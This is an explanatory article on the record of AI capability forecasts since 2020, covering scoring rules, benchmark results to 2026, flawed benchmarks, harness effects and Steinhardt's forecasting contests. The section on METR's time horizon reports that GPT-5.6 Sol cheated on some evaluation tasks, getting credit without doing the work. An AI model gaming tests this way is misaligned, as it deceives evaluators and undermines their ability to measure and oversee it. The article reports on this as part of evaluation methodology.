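# The track record of skeptical and optimistic predictions about AI capabilities since 2020

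## What counts as denying an AI capability, and how predictions are scored

Predictions about artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities are statements about which tasks AI systems will be able to do, and by when. Researchers, professional forecasters, company leaders and critics have published many since 2020, and enough of the dates have passed to compare the predictions with the results. In August 2021, for example, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt and his group opened a contest in which forecasters predicted the best score an AI system would reach by June 2022 on MATH, a test of competition mathematics. The best score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7%, and the result was 50.3%.

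The forecasters missed by a wide margin, but they had not denied that AI could improve at this, since they expected the best score to nearly double in a year. Someone who said in 2021 that no AI system would ever do competition mathematics was making a different claim. The 50.3% result has no bearing on a third claim, that it would hardly matter if an AI system could do competition mathematics.

Public argument tends to treat such claims as one. Louis Rosenberg, who heads an AI company, asked in an essay for Big Think why the public had come to believe that AI is stalling, that its output is "slop" and that the boom is a bubble. He attributed these beliefs to denial, the first stage of grief, and pointed to the leap in capability that Google's Gemini 3 had just made. That leap is good evidence that AI isn't stalling, but it has little bearing on whether the boom is a bubble, since a company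 can build a much better model and still lose money on it.

### Four claims and the evidence that bears on them

A single system that does X refutes the prediction that "AI will never do X", but nothing short of a proof that X is impossible can confirm it, because a later system might still do X. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Dan Luu scored the public predictions of one well-known AI critic but left out the claim that progress towards artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most or all tasks) will never happen, partly because no date could prove it right. Without proofs of impossibility, the only "never" predictions that can be settled are the wrong ones, so a tally of settled predictions shows a 100% failure rate regardless of the forecasters' judgment. The share of "never" predictions from 2020 that still stand would be more informative, but calculating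 it requires a list that somebody made in 2020.

"AI will not do X by year Y" is a fairer bet than a denial with no deadline, because either side can be proved wrong. It needs a named test, a threshold and a date. "No system will score above 50% on MATH by 30 June 2022" has all three, and it turned out to be narrowly false. With "AI will not be able to do serious mathematics by 2022", both sides could have claimed to be right. Even when a dated denial comes true, being right about 2022 is weak evidence of being right about 2030.

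Some skeptics accept that AI does X in tests but deny that it does X reliably in use. A higher score on the same test cannot refute this claim. Testing it requires counting errors when people use the system for real work, and the claim has to state what error rate would be good enough. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, deBoer argues that for many critical tasks, the trouble with invented facts is that they occur at all, however rarely. This is the strictest possible standard, and no number of error-free tasks can show that a system meets it. About 300 are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. If the standard were 1% or 0.1%, a trial could settle the dispute for the system tested, though the result may not hold for the next system.

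"AI does X but it will change little" is an impact prediction, meaning a prediction about use, revenue, productivity or jobs. Even a perfect test score can't refute it. deBoer compares AI to the Human Genome Project, which he remembers as a scientific effort that was supposed to transform medicine and had underwhelming consequences. Checking such a claim requires economic data, a date and a rough definition of "little". The date is hard to choose because slow adoption and a small effect look much the same for the first few years.

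One common argument fits none of the four. deBoer also defends the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", systems that string together likely words without any reasoning, and he holds that this is true whatever the models can do. A claim about how a system works may be right or wrong, but if no performance counts against it, it predicts no performance either. Readers who take it as a forecast of what AI will fail at are adding something. (deBoer adds some of it himself when he cites ChatGPT's defeat at chess by a 1978 games console. A later model could reverse that result, and the theory as he states it would survive.)

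In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, the computational linguist Emily Bender (2026) objects to Rosenberg's use of the word "denial." She argues that the label portrays opponents of the industry as frightened or under-informed, and that it shifts the discussion to whether AI is real, when she wants to discuss the harm done in making and selling it. She has a point, because much of what critics say is not a forecast and no benchmark could score it. The neutral term *capability denial* describes a prediction rather than a person, and covers only the prediction that AI cannot do a given task or will not do it by a given date. A *skeptic* is someone who publicly predicts slower or more limited progress than most commentators of the time, and may make no capability denials.

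### Scoring a forecast

A single-number forecast gives little indication of how surprised to be if it turns out wrong. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, a review of survey forecasts by the research organisation Epoch AI, lists a median forecast of 62% on a test of cybersecurity tasks, meaning half the participants expected less and half expected more. The actual result was 82%. Whether a 20-point miss is surprising depends on how wide a range the participants had in mind.

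Better forecasts give probabilities for the whole range of possible results. The median is the value that the forecaster thinks the result is equally likely to fall above or below. A 90% range leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the forecast. A forecaster is *calibrated* if their stated probabilities match how often things happen, so about nine in ten results should fall inside a calibrated forecaster's 90% ranges. The *percentile of the outcome* is the true result's position in the forecast. A result at the 50th percentile equals the forecaster's median, and one at the 99th means that the forecaster gave only a 1% chance to a result at least that high.

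The 2022 mathematics score fell in "the far right tail" of the forecast, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) quotes Steinhardt. By the next year Steinhardt had registered forecasts of his own. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that a MATH score of 69.6% fell at his 41st percentile and that a score of 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell at his 66th. These results are poor evidence that forecasters underestimate AI, although the review offers both as further evidence of it. The 41st percentile is slightly below his median forecast, and the 66th is not unusually far above it.

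*AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt's review of the contest's second year, faults the forecasters because one of the two results fell far outside their predicted range, after both had done so the year before. Three such misses out of four are hard to attribute to bad luck. But benchmark scores tend to rise together when better models arrive, so misses in the same year can share a cause, which makes them weaker evidence of poor forecasting than the same number of independent misses.

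For questions with a yes or no answer, the usual measure is the Brier score. The forecaster gives a probability *p*, the outcome *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and the score over *N* questions is the average squared gap:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

Lower is better. A forecast of 90% costs 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it does not. The score goes back to a weather forecaster's problem. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a measure that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they believed. Under his rule a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating an honest probability, and anyone who hopes to gain by answering only 0 or 1, without the skill to back it, is "fooling nobody but himself". (Brier added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2, twice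 the modern figures.)

### When "always say no" works

Suppose there are ten questions about whether AI will do something by the end of the year, and the answer to two of them turns out to be yes. A forecaster who answers 0% every time gets no penalty on the eight no's and a penalty of 1 on each yes, for an average score of 2/10, or 0.20. A forecaster who answers 20% every time gets a penalty of 0.04 on each no and 0.64 on each yes, for an average of 1.60/10, or 0.16. If eight of the ten answers were yes instead, the first forecaster's score would be 0.80.

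| Answer to every question | 2 of 10 come true | 5 of 10 come true | 8 of 10 come true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.16 |

None of the forecasters in this table uses any knowledge of AI, so their scores depend entirely on which questions were chosen. Forecasting platforms, the websites that collect and combine many people's forecasts, tend to ask about events that do not happen. Metaculus, one of the largest, reports that 80% of the yes-or-no questions in its spring 2025 tournament ended in "no", as do 70% of the questions on its main feed. A set of questions about benchmark thresholds can favour either answer, depending on how high the thresholds are and how far off the deadlines are. Wording matters too, because a forecaster who always says "no" gives the optimist's answer to "Will this test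 still be unsolved in December?"

Meteorologists faced this problem in 1884, when Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of 2,803 tornado forecasts, 96.6% of which were correct (Murphy 1996, *The Finley Affair*). Within two months, the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out that forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been correct in 98.2% of cases. But Finley had predicted 28 of the 51 tornadoes, with 72 false alarms, while the constant "no" would have predicted none. That same year, the philosopher C. S. Peirce proposed a fairer measure, which subtracts the share of tornado-free periods with a false alarm from the share of tornadoes predicted. Finley scores 0.52 and the constant "no" scores 0. Someone who dismisses every claimed AI breakthrough can similarly be right nearly every time while missing all the real ones.

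Betting "no" can win most of the time and still lose money. Protos' *This bot only bets 'No' on Polymarket* describes a program that buys "no" on a betting site whenever a bet that pays $1 costs 65 cents or less. At 65 cents, it breaks even only if "no" comes up 65% of the time. Other bettors also know that most things do not happen, so the price already reflects this. According to Protos, the program's creator keeps losing money.

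In a 2023 analysis, Metaculus gave its users' combined forecasts a Brier score of 0.207 on 64 AI questions. It rejected the charge that this was "near chance", since a constant 50% scores 0.25 and random answers average 0.33. The defence is partly fair, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster does no better than 0.207 on questions that really are close to even. But a constant 50% is an easy baseline to beat. If about 30% of those questions resolved yes, as on the main feed, a constant 30% would have scored 0.21, though a forecaster would have had to guess that share in advance. The 64 questions also mix capabilities with laws, funding and company strategy, so the score is weaker evidence about benchmark forecasting than it seems. Two people's Brier scores are comparable only if they answered the same questions, because the formula doesn't account for difficulty.

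### Lists of failed predictions

Much of what circulates about the record of AI predictions consists of lists of quotations that turned out to be wrong. Their compilers choose the quotations after the results are known, usually favor one side, and leave out the predictions that held up. A reader who sees five failures can't tell whether the person quoted made five predictions or five hundred.

Luu's review began with a list of high-profile failed predictions that a user of a pro-AI Reddit forum had posted against the critic Ed Zitron. The list counted as false a prediction that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months, but Zitron had written that the company would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it did raise the money. Luu could not tell whether the misreading was bias or an honest mistake. For his own review, he had a chatbot list predictions without favoring right or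 wrong ones. He then read the posts behind them and discarded any predictions that were unfalsifiable.

Luu also excluded the OpenAI prediction, although it came true, and Zitron's defenders might object. He reasoned that a company whose costs exceed its revenue must either find money or fail, so the prediction was close to a tautology, and that counting near-certain predictions can hide a bad record. For example, one wrong forecast made at 99% confidence has a Brier score of 0.98, but averaging it with 99 correct forecasts at the same confidence gives 0.01, close to a perfect 0. Still, the scorer already knows the results when judging which predictions are too easy to count. Luu thinks a proper assessment would need several people to rate the predictions independently, and he expects that his own post contains errors.

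Admirers can be as selective as critics. Luu notes that fans of the futurist Ray Kurzweil cite an accuracy of 86%, while Luu's own check of the same predictions found 7%. Contests and surveys that collect forecasts before the event avoid most of this selectivity because they record the questions and forecasts before anyone knows which forecasts will be right, though the results still depend on who wrote the questions.

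### Who "the public" is

Claims about whether the public saw AI progress coming rely on evidence from three groups that have little in common. Pollsters survey samples meant to represent a country's adults, mostly about their hopes, worries and rough expectations, and seldom ask for a number that could later be checked against a benchmark.

Users of forecasting platforms do give such numbers, but they are volunteers who enjoy forecasting, so there is little reason to think they are typical of other people. The 64 questions in the Metaculus analysis drew 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people, about five each.

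Researchers also recruit lay participants to answer the same questions as experts, and some studies accept only college graduates. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study of this design, in which Karger and colleagues wrote 200 questions and gave each participant 20 at random. The paper calls the lay group "the general public", but these participants completed a forecasting exercise, which is quite different from answering an opinion poll. When platform users underestimate a benchmark score, that is no evidence of what a national sample would have said, and a poll that finds widespread worry about AI is not a forecast of any score.

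## What AI systems scored on benchmarks from 2021 to 2026

Most capability forecasts that can be checked predict benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It is *saturated* when top scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates systems. MATH and MMLU, the tests in Steinhardt's contest, were more or less saturated by the end of 2024. Researchers had by then begun to build harder tests, and some of those became saturated in little more than a year.

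| Measure | What a system must do | Early score | Later score | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert-written questions from many academic fields | 9% (January 2025) | 48% (February 2026) | 13 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one | 3% (May 2025) | 84.6% (February 2026) | 9 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn an unfamiliar game without instructions and finish it in few moves | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) | 6 |
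| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve unpublished, research-level mathematics problems | 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix a reported fault in a real Python project | 33% (August 2024) | 80.9% (end of 2025) | 16 |
| METR's time horizon | Complete software tasks; the figure is the length of task a system completes half the time | 50 minutes (March 2025) | at least 16 hours (May 2026) | 14 |
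| Epoch Capabilities Index | Nothing of its own; it combines scores from many benchmarks | 126 (March 2023) | 167 (September 2026) | 42 |

Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think set both of the February 2026 scores. Google reported the Humanity's Last Exam score itself, while ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind the ARC tests, verified the other. Stronger models have come out since, so both scores are best read as minimums. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the September scores. The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports the 97.6%, which is 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. The Epoch index has no maximum. Epoch calculated the 2023 value, for OpenAI's GPT-4, retrospectively.

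Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, now top the Epoch index, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Another composite, the Intelligence Index, ranks Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, five points above GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, lists nine benchmarks that OpenAI graphed for the November launch, which include none of the seven measures in the table. Companies tend to stop reporting a test once models score close to the maximum, so no single test gives a continuous record from 2021 to 2026.

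### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, two AI systems reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the annual contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. Contestants have two 4.5-hour sessions to write full proofs for six problems, each worth up to seven points. An advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental OpenAI model each solved five problems for 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for gold that year.

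Both systems read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, within the contestants' time limits. OpenAI said its model had no internet access or other tools. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had earned a silver-level 28 points under much easier conditions, because people first translated the problems into a formal language and the systems took up to three days to solve some of them.

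The IMO's coordinators graded Google's proofs by the criteria they used for students. OpenAI hired three former medallists to grade its proofs, and they had to agree on every score. Google's result is therefore better verified, although OpenAI published its proofs for anyone to check. Neither system was available to the public at the time. MathArena, a project that tests models on new competition problems, graded the models that were, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got 13 points, short of the 19 needed for bronze. So a forecast about "AI" at the 2025 Olympiad could be right or wrong depending on whether it covered unreleased systems.

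### Flat stretches and sudden rises

Scores stayed flat the longest on the first ARC test, from 2019. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and its GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, the company's o3 scored 75.7%. A forecast that extended the trend of the previous four years would have been below 10%.

The best score on ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, rose from about 3% to 84.6% in nine months. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The best score was 0.5% at the benchmark's launch in March 2026, 30.2% in July (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5), and 62.7% in early September.

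Scores on some tests also jumped and then rose more slowly. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 55.0% in late 2024 to 71.7% when OpenAI announced o3, and to 80.9% a year later, according to Epoch AI's survey review. The o3 announcement also raised the best score on FrontierMath's original, easier tiers from 2% to 24%, and it reached 40.7% by the end of 2025.

Part of this pattern comes from measuring in percentages. Suppose a system's chance of solving a problem depends on the gap between its ability *a* and the problem's difficulty *d*:

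chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *d*))

If a model's ability starts four units below the difficulty of a typical problem and rises by two units a year, its yearly scores are 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Although ability rises steadily, the score gains 10 points in the first year, 38 in each of the next two and 10 in the last. Scores will roughly follow this pattern on a test whose problems are all about equally hard, but will climb more evenly if difficulty varies widely.

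The Epoch index estimates models' abilities and benchmarks' difficulties together, so it rises more smoothly than scores on individual benchmarks. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 thirteen months later. That is about 16 points a year, close to Epoch's stated trend of 14 since September 2024. Over roughly the same months, AI systems went from solving almost none of FrontierMath Tier 4 to solving almost all of it.

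There is some evidence of a real acceleration at Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on Anthropic's version of the index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore can't check much of the argument surrounding that figure.

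### Faulty problems and leaked answers

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*). After human review, the final figure was 42%. In Tier 4, 19 of the original 50 problems were faulty, and Epoch AI corrected 12 and removed 7, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The changes raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

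Early scores on the original FrontierMath Tier 4 may overstate how far AI had to go, because even a perfect mathematician might have scored little more than 60%. Technical errors also contributed to some low scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that xAI's Grok 4 scored 2% in July 2025, or one problem out of 48. Network and similar errors affected eight problems in that run, and Epoch marked most of them as wrong. In January 2026, Epoch also found that its grader had rejected correct answers from five configurations of OpenAI's models.

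None of this explains the rise to 97.6%. Dropping all 19 faulty problems from the original test would raise a score of 5% to at most about 8%.

Leaked answers are a more awkward possibility, because OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of its problems. In the original Tier 4 set, OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI holds back the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* offers a rough check. Across two runs, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems, including five from the held-back set. It therefore solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could not see and 11% of those OpenAI could see. Training on the answers would produce the opposite pattern. Eight problems are too few to settle much, but these results don't support the suspicion that leaked answers raised the score.

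OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, but in February 2026 it published an audit and said the benchmark was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. Its staff had examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of those 138 had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

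Those percentages come to about 82 faulty problems out of 500, so a system that wrote only correct code, with no other help, would probably score about 84%. Before the audit, Epoch had estimated an error rate of 5–10% and doubted that faulty problems explained why scores stalled near 80%. The audit makes that explanation much more plausible. It also casts doubt on any score well above 84%, since a model can pass a faulty check by reproducing a memorized copy of the published fix. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, then audited it later in 2026 and found faulty problems there too.

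### The software around the model

A language model needs surrounding software, called a *harness*, to pass it information and carry out its actions. On ARC-AGI-3, the choice of harness affected scores more than most changes of model did. ARC Prize published two results for GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% with its Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter.

The Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It gives the model all the information needed to solve a game, but the model carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve hidden reasoning between moves and condense long histories. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting switched off, far above its best result on the Standard harness.

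OpenAI had complained about this before Astra came out. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model got past the first level with the official harness. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. The low scores of spring and summer 2026 therefore partly measured how well models coped without a memory they would otherwise have had. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should manage without such settings, and that only a shared harness allows a fair comparison between companies. Both positions are reasonable, because the two harnesses measure different things.

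Comparing scores from the two harnesses is misleading. Many reports of Astra's launch set its 99.9% beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet's own coverage did so. With the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% for Astra. A forecast that names a test, a threshold and a date may still be too vague to judge if it doesn't name the harness. "Above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 by October 2026" came true only with the harness that produced Astra's 99.9%.

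Before launch, ARC Prize expected that AI systems that solved its games would still need many more moves than people. It had tested about 500 members of the public and calculated the median number of moves among those who finished each level. With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than this median on 96% of levels. ARC Prize says its expectation still holds for brute-force methods, but that leading models that have worked out a game's rules now generally play about as efficiently as people.

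### Cheating, and how far to trust the time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which is attractive for long-run forecasts because it has no maximum score. METR times skilled people on each task, runs an AI system on the same tasks, and fits a curve that gives the system's chance of success at each task length. The 50% horizon is the length at which that chance falls to one half. It measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the system works on them.

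The estimates depend heavily on the tasks. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes on its first set of tasks and at 3 hours 34 minutes on a larger one, then corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated recent values by up to a fifth. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the larger set, so the table gives only a lower bound for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

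When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on some tasks, getting credit without doing the work. METR uses automated searches to find suspicious runs, which people then review and rescore. But rescoring can't show how well the model would have done without cheating, so the estimate of its ability may be too low if cheated runs count as failures and too high if they count as successes. Few of the tasks are very long, so a handful of these scoring decisions can change the estimate a lot. METR said its figures for the model were not robust.

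*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an analysis from outside METR, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including the attempts at which people failed. It found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time (how long the horizon takes to double) changed by less than 10% in every version. The analysis is a pseudonymous blog post with mostly AI-written code, and ErnestScribbler notes that the trend could still be biased if METR recruited stronger people for the harder tasks.

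The other analysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), questions whether equal multiples of task length are equally hard to achieve. Across 228 tasks and 26 systems, it found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Raising the length of task AI could do from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading systems passed through the easier range between 2023, when GPT-4 reached 3.5 minutes, and early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour. This makes growth in those two years look faster than it was, but it can't explain the growth since.

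### Which conclusions survive

Changes in the harness and known benchmark errors do not explain away the large rises in scores. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply even with the same harness, and the rises on FrontierMath Tier 4 are many times larger than the known errors could produce. The Olympiad result is the least open to the concern that models had trained on the problems, since the problems were new in July 2025. SWE-bench Verified is weaker evidence, because faulty checks lowered scores while familiarity with the problems raised them, and nobody has measured the two effects well enough to correct for them.

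Benchmark results are too imprecise to support fine distinctions. A forecast that missed a SWE-bench Verified score by four points, or predicted a time horizon of ten hours when METR reported fourteen, may have been as accurate as the measurement. The results also can't show that one company's model is slightly ahead of another's, unless both used the same harness and the same version of the test.

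Every test in the table also has answers that someone can check against a fixed standard, usually by computer. In November 2026 METR added much longer tasks, and some that call for judgment, in an update whose title describes capabilities that "are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Performance on checkable work kept growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

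## Prize contests that forecast benchmark scores, 2019 to 2023

Steinhardt's contest ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate forecasts, and took entries until the end of September 2021. Participants gave probability distributions for the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, paid for the contest. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000, with more of the money going to forecasts for the later dates.

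Two of the benchmarks test language models. MATH consists of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, according to *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021). A system gets credit only if its final answer exactly matches the correct one, so lucky guesses are rare. Computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90% on MATH, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence. MMLU has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) reports that people with no special training scored 34.5% and estimates that experts would score 89.8%.

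The other two test computer vision. In Something Something v2, a system has to recognise actions in short videos. In the adversarial version of CIFAR-10, it has to classify small pictures subtly altered to fool it.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Where the result fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Above the 90% range |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | Above the 90% range |
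| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Inside the range, on the high side |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 70.4% | 66.6% | Inside the range, on the low side |

If the four results were independent, a calibrated forecaster would see two or more of them fall outside the 90% ranges only about 5% of the time. MATH and MMLU both measure language models, so their results are not fully independent and the record is a little less damning. The MATH miss is harder to excuse because it was so large. The forecasters thought a score above 20% by the first deadline was extremely unlikely. They expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, so AI was already about three years ahead of their forecast at the first deadline. The best score had reached 94.8% by January 2025, according to Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021).

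Steinhardt found the shortfall on adversarial CIFAR-10 somewhat worrying because it suggested that safety was improving more slowly than capability. The shortfall is weak evidence for that, since it was a single result, four points below the forecast and within the predicted range.

### How Minerva reached 50%

Google's Minerva model produced the 50.3%. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google made Minerva by training PaLM, a general language model, further on technical text. PaLM has 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The extra text included 118 gigabytes of scientific papers and web pages with formulas, according to the catalogue *Transformer models* (2023). Minerva used no calculator or other tools.

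In *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*, written in July 2022, Steinhardt explained why Minerva succeeded. Minerva wrote out its working before answering, and its training text included formulas that earlier web-scraping programs often discarded. It also solved each problem many times and submitted its most common answer. This helped because there are many ways to get a problem wrong and usually few ways to get it right, so wrong answers are less likely to match one another. Voting this way added almost 17 points, while using the full-sized model instead of one with 62 billion parameters added only 7.

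Without voting, Minerva would have scored about 33%, still far above what the forecasters thought likely. The 2021 paper that introduced MATH had reported that accuracy rose very slowly as models grew, and that if this continued, substantial progress would need better algorithms and not just larger models. Minerva's results largely support this, since voting raised its score more than twice as much as a nearly ninefold increase in size did. Planned Obsolescence takes the paper's remark to imply that good scores were a long way off. That would be a separate prediction, and it would be wrong, because the better methods arrived within 16 months. At least one person had gone further and told Steinhardt's group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

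Google published the result on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. Steinhardt heard that this was a coincidence. The previous best score was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the official result would have been below the 12.7% forecast, and the forecasters would have seemed slightly too optimistic about MATH. But they would have been no better at judging the pace of progress, because one day into the next forecasting year the best score would already have been more than double their forecast for June 2023. A single date is a crude test when scores move in jumps, so it helped that the contest had four dates.

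### Were the forecasters simply bad at this?

Steinhardt considered several excuses for the forecasters. With 60 to 70 people sharing each pool, the prize money averaged only about $80 per person for each benchmark, or $20 for each yearly forecast. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution people could enter on some questions, so their stated ranges may have been narrower than the ones they believed. Professional forecasters also mostly practise on geopolitics, which may prepare them poorly for machine learning.

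The contest's interface, which limited the shape of the distributions forecasters could enter, may account for some of the miss on MMLU but probably very little of the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, who was first on the overall leaderboard of the forecasting platform INFER, published his own entries for the contest. He expected slower progress than the crowd did on all four benchmarks. He later estimated a 90% chance that the MATH result would still have been above his 95th percentile if he could have entered a distribution of any shape. On MMLU, he put the chance at 40% that a freer interface would have brought the result inside his 90% range.

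Steinhardt also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 to predict the best MATH score in 2026. These forecasters had a good record and a particular interest in AI, and their software didn't restrict the shape of a forecast. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that the best score in 2026 would be higher than the one Minerva reached in June 2022. Good pay and good software evidently weren't enough to get MATH right. Lifland was a member of Samotsvety, however, so the two checks may not be independent.

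Steinhardt believes that the typical machine learning researcher would have done even worse. His reasons are that he tends to expect faster progress than his colleagues do, and that even he thought the crowd's forecasts were aggressive. He had found it hard to believe that AI might score 80% by 2028. By June 2024 the score was 90%, according to Marginal Revolution's *AI trends relative to AI predictions* (2024). His guess about other researchers is plausible, but nobody had registered forecasts that could confirm it.

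In his *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022*, Lifland blames himself for overlooking how many easy improvements researchers would find once GPT-3 had drawn them to language models. He also thinks he paid too little attention to how quickly scores usually rise on new language benchmarks such as SuperGLUE, where AI passed human performance in about a year and a half. A reader of Steinhardt's review gave a closer match, LAMBADA, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year, almost exactly as it did on MATH. The reader acknowledged the benefit of hindsight, but the LAMBADA figures were public in 2021 and would have justified a much wider forecast range.

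After the MATH result, Lifland moved his median date for an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad from 2047 to 2033. An AI won gold in 2025, eight years before his revised date.

### The second year

In July 2022, Steinhardt and his research group spent an hour making forecasts for June 2023. The best MATH score had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and the same pace for another year would have brought it to 85%. But progress on other benchmarks had often slowed after a big early jump, so Steinhardt assumed 60% of the earlier pace, which gave 71%. Adding up the improvements that researchers might still make also gave him about 71%. He allowed a 12% chance of almost no progress, in case no laboratory published a relevant model. He then raised his median to 73% because Metaculus users forecast 74%.

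| Benchmark | Steinhardt's median | Hypermind's median in July 2022 | Result, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 73% | 64.1% | 69.6% |
| MMLU | 82% | 72.5% | 86.4% |

These two results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's forecasts. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, he judges that Metaculus users did slightly better than he did. His success was not independent of theirs, because he had moved his MATH forecast towards theirs and checked his MMLU forecast against theirs before settling on it. He acknowledges that two forecasts are a small sample.

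Hypermind's forecasters did reasonably well on MATH, where the result was within their range, but they missed MMLU badly for the second time. They had until the middle of August, four weeks after Steinhardt published his reasoning. (By his reading, superforecasters in a separate 2022 tournament probably also expected too little on the two benchmarks.)

Public information was already enough to show that the MMLU forecast was low. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record with 67.5%, but it scored only 54.9% on the science and mathematics subjects, where Minerva scored 75.0%. Those make up 19 of the 57 subjects. A system that matched Minerva on them and Chinchilla on the rest would have scored

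67.5 + (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 74.2%

A combination of two existing models would have beaten the score that Hypermind's forecasters expected for a year later. Steinhardt gave a 65% chance that somebody would build such a system. Google's Flan-PaLM reached 75.2% that October.

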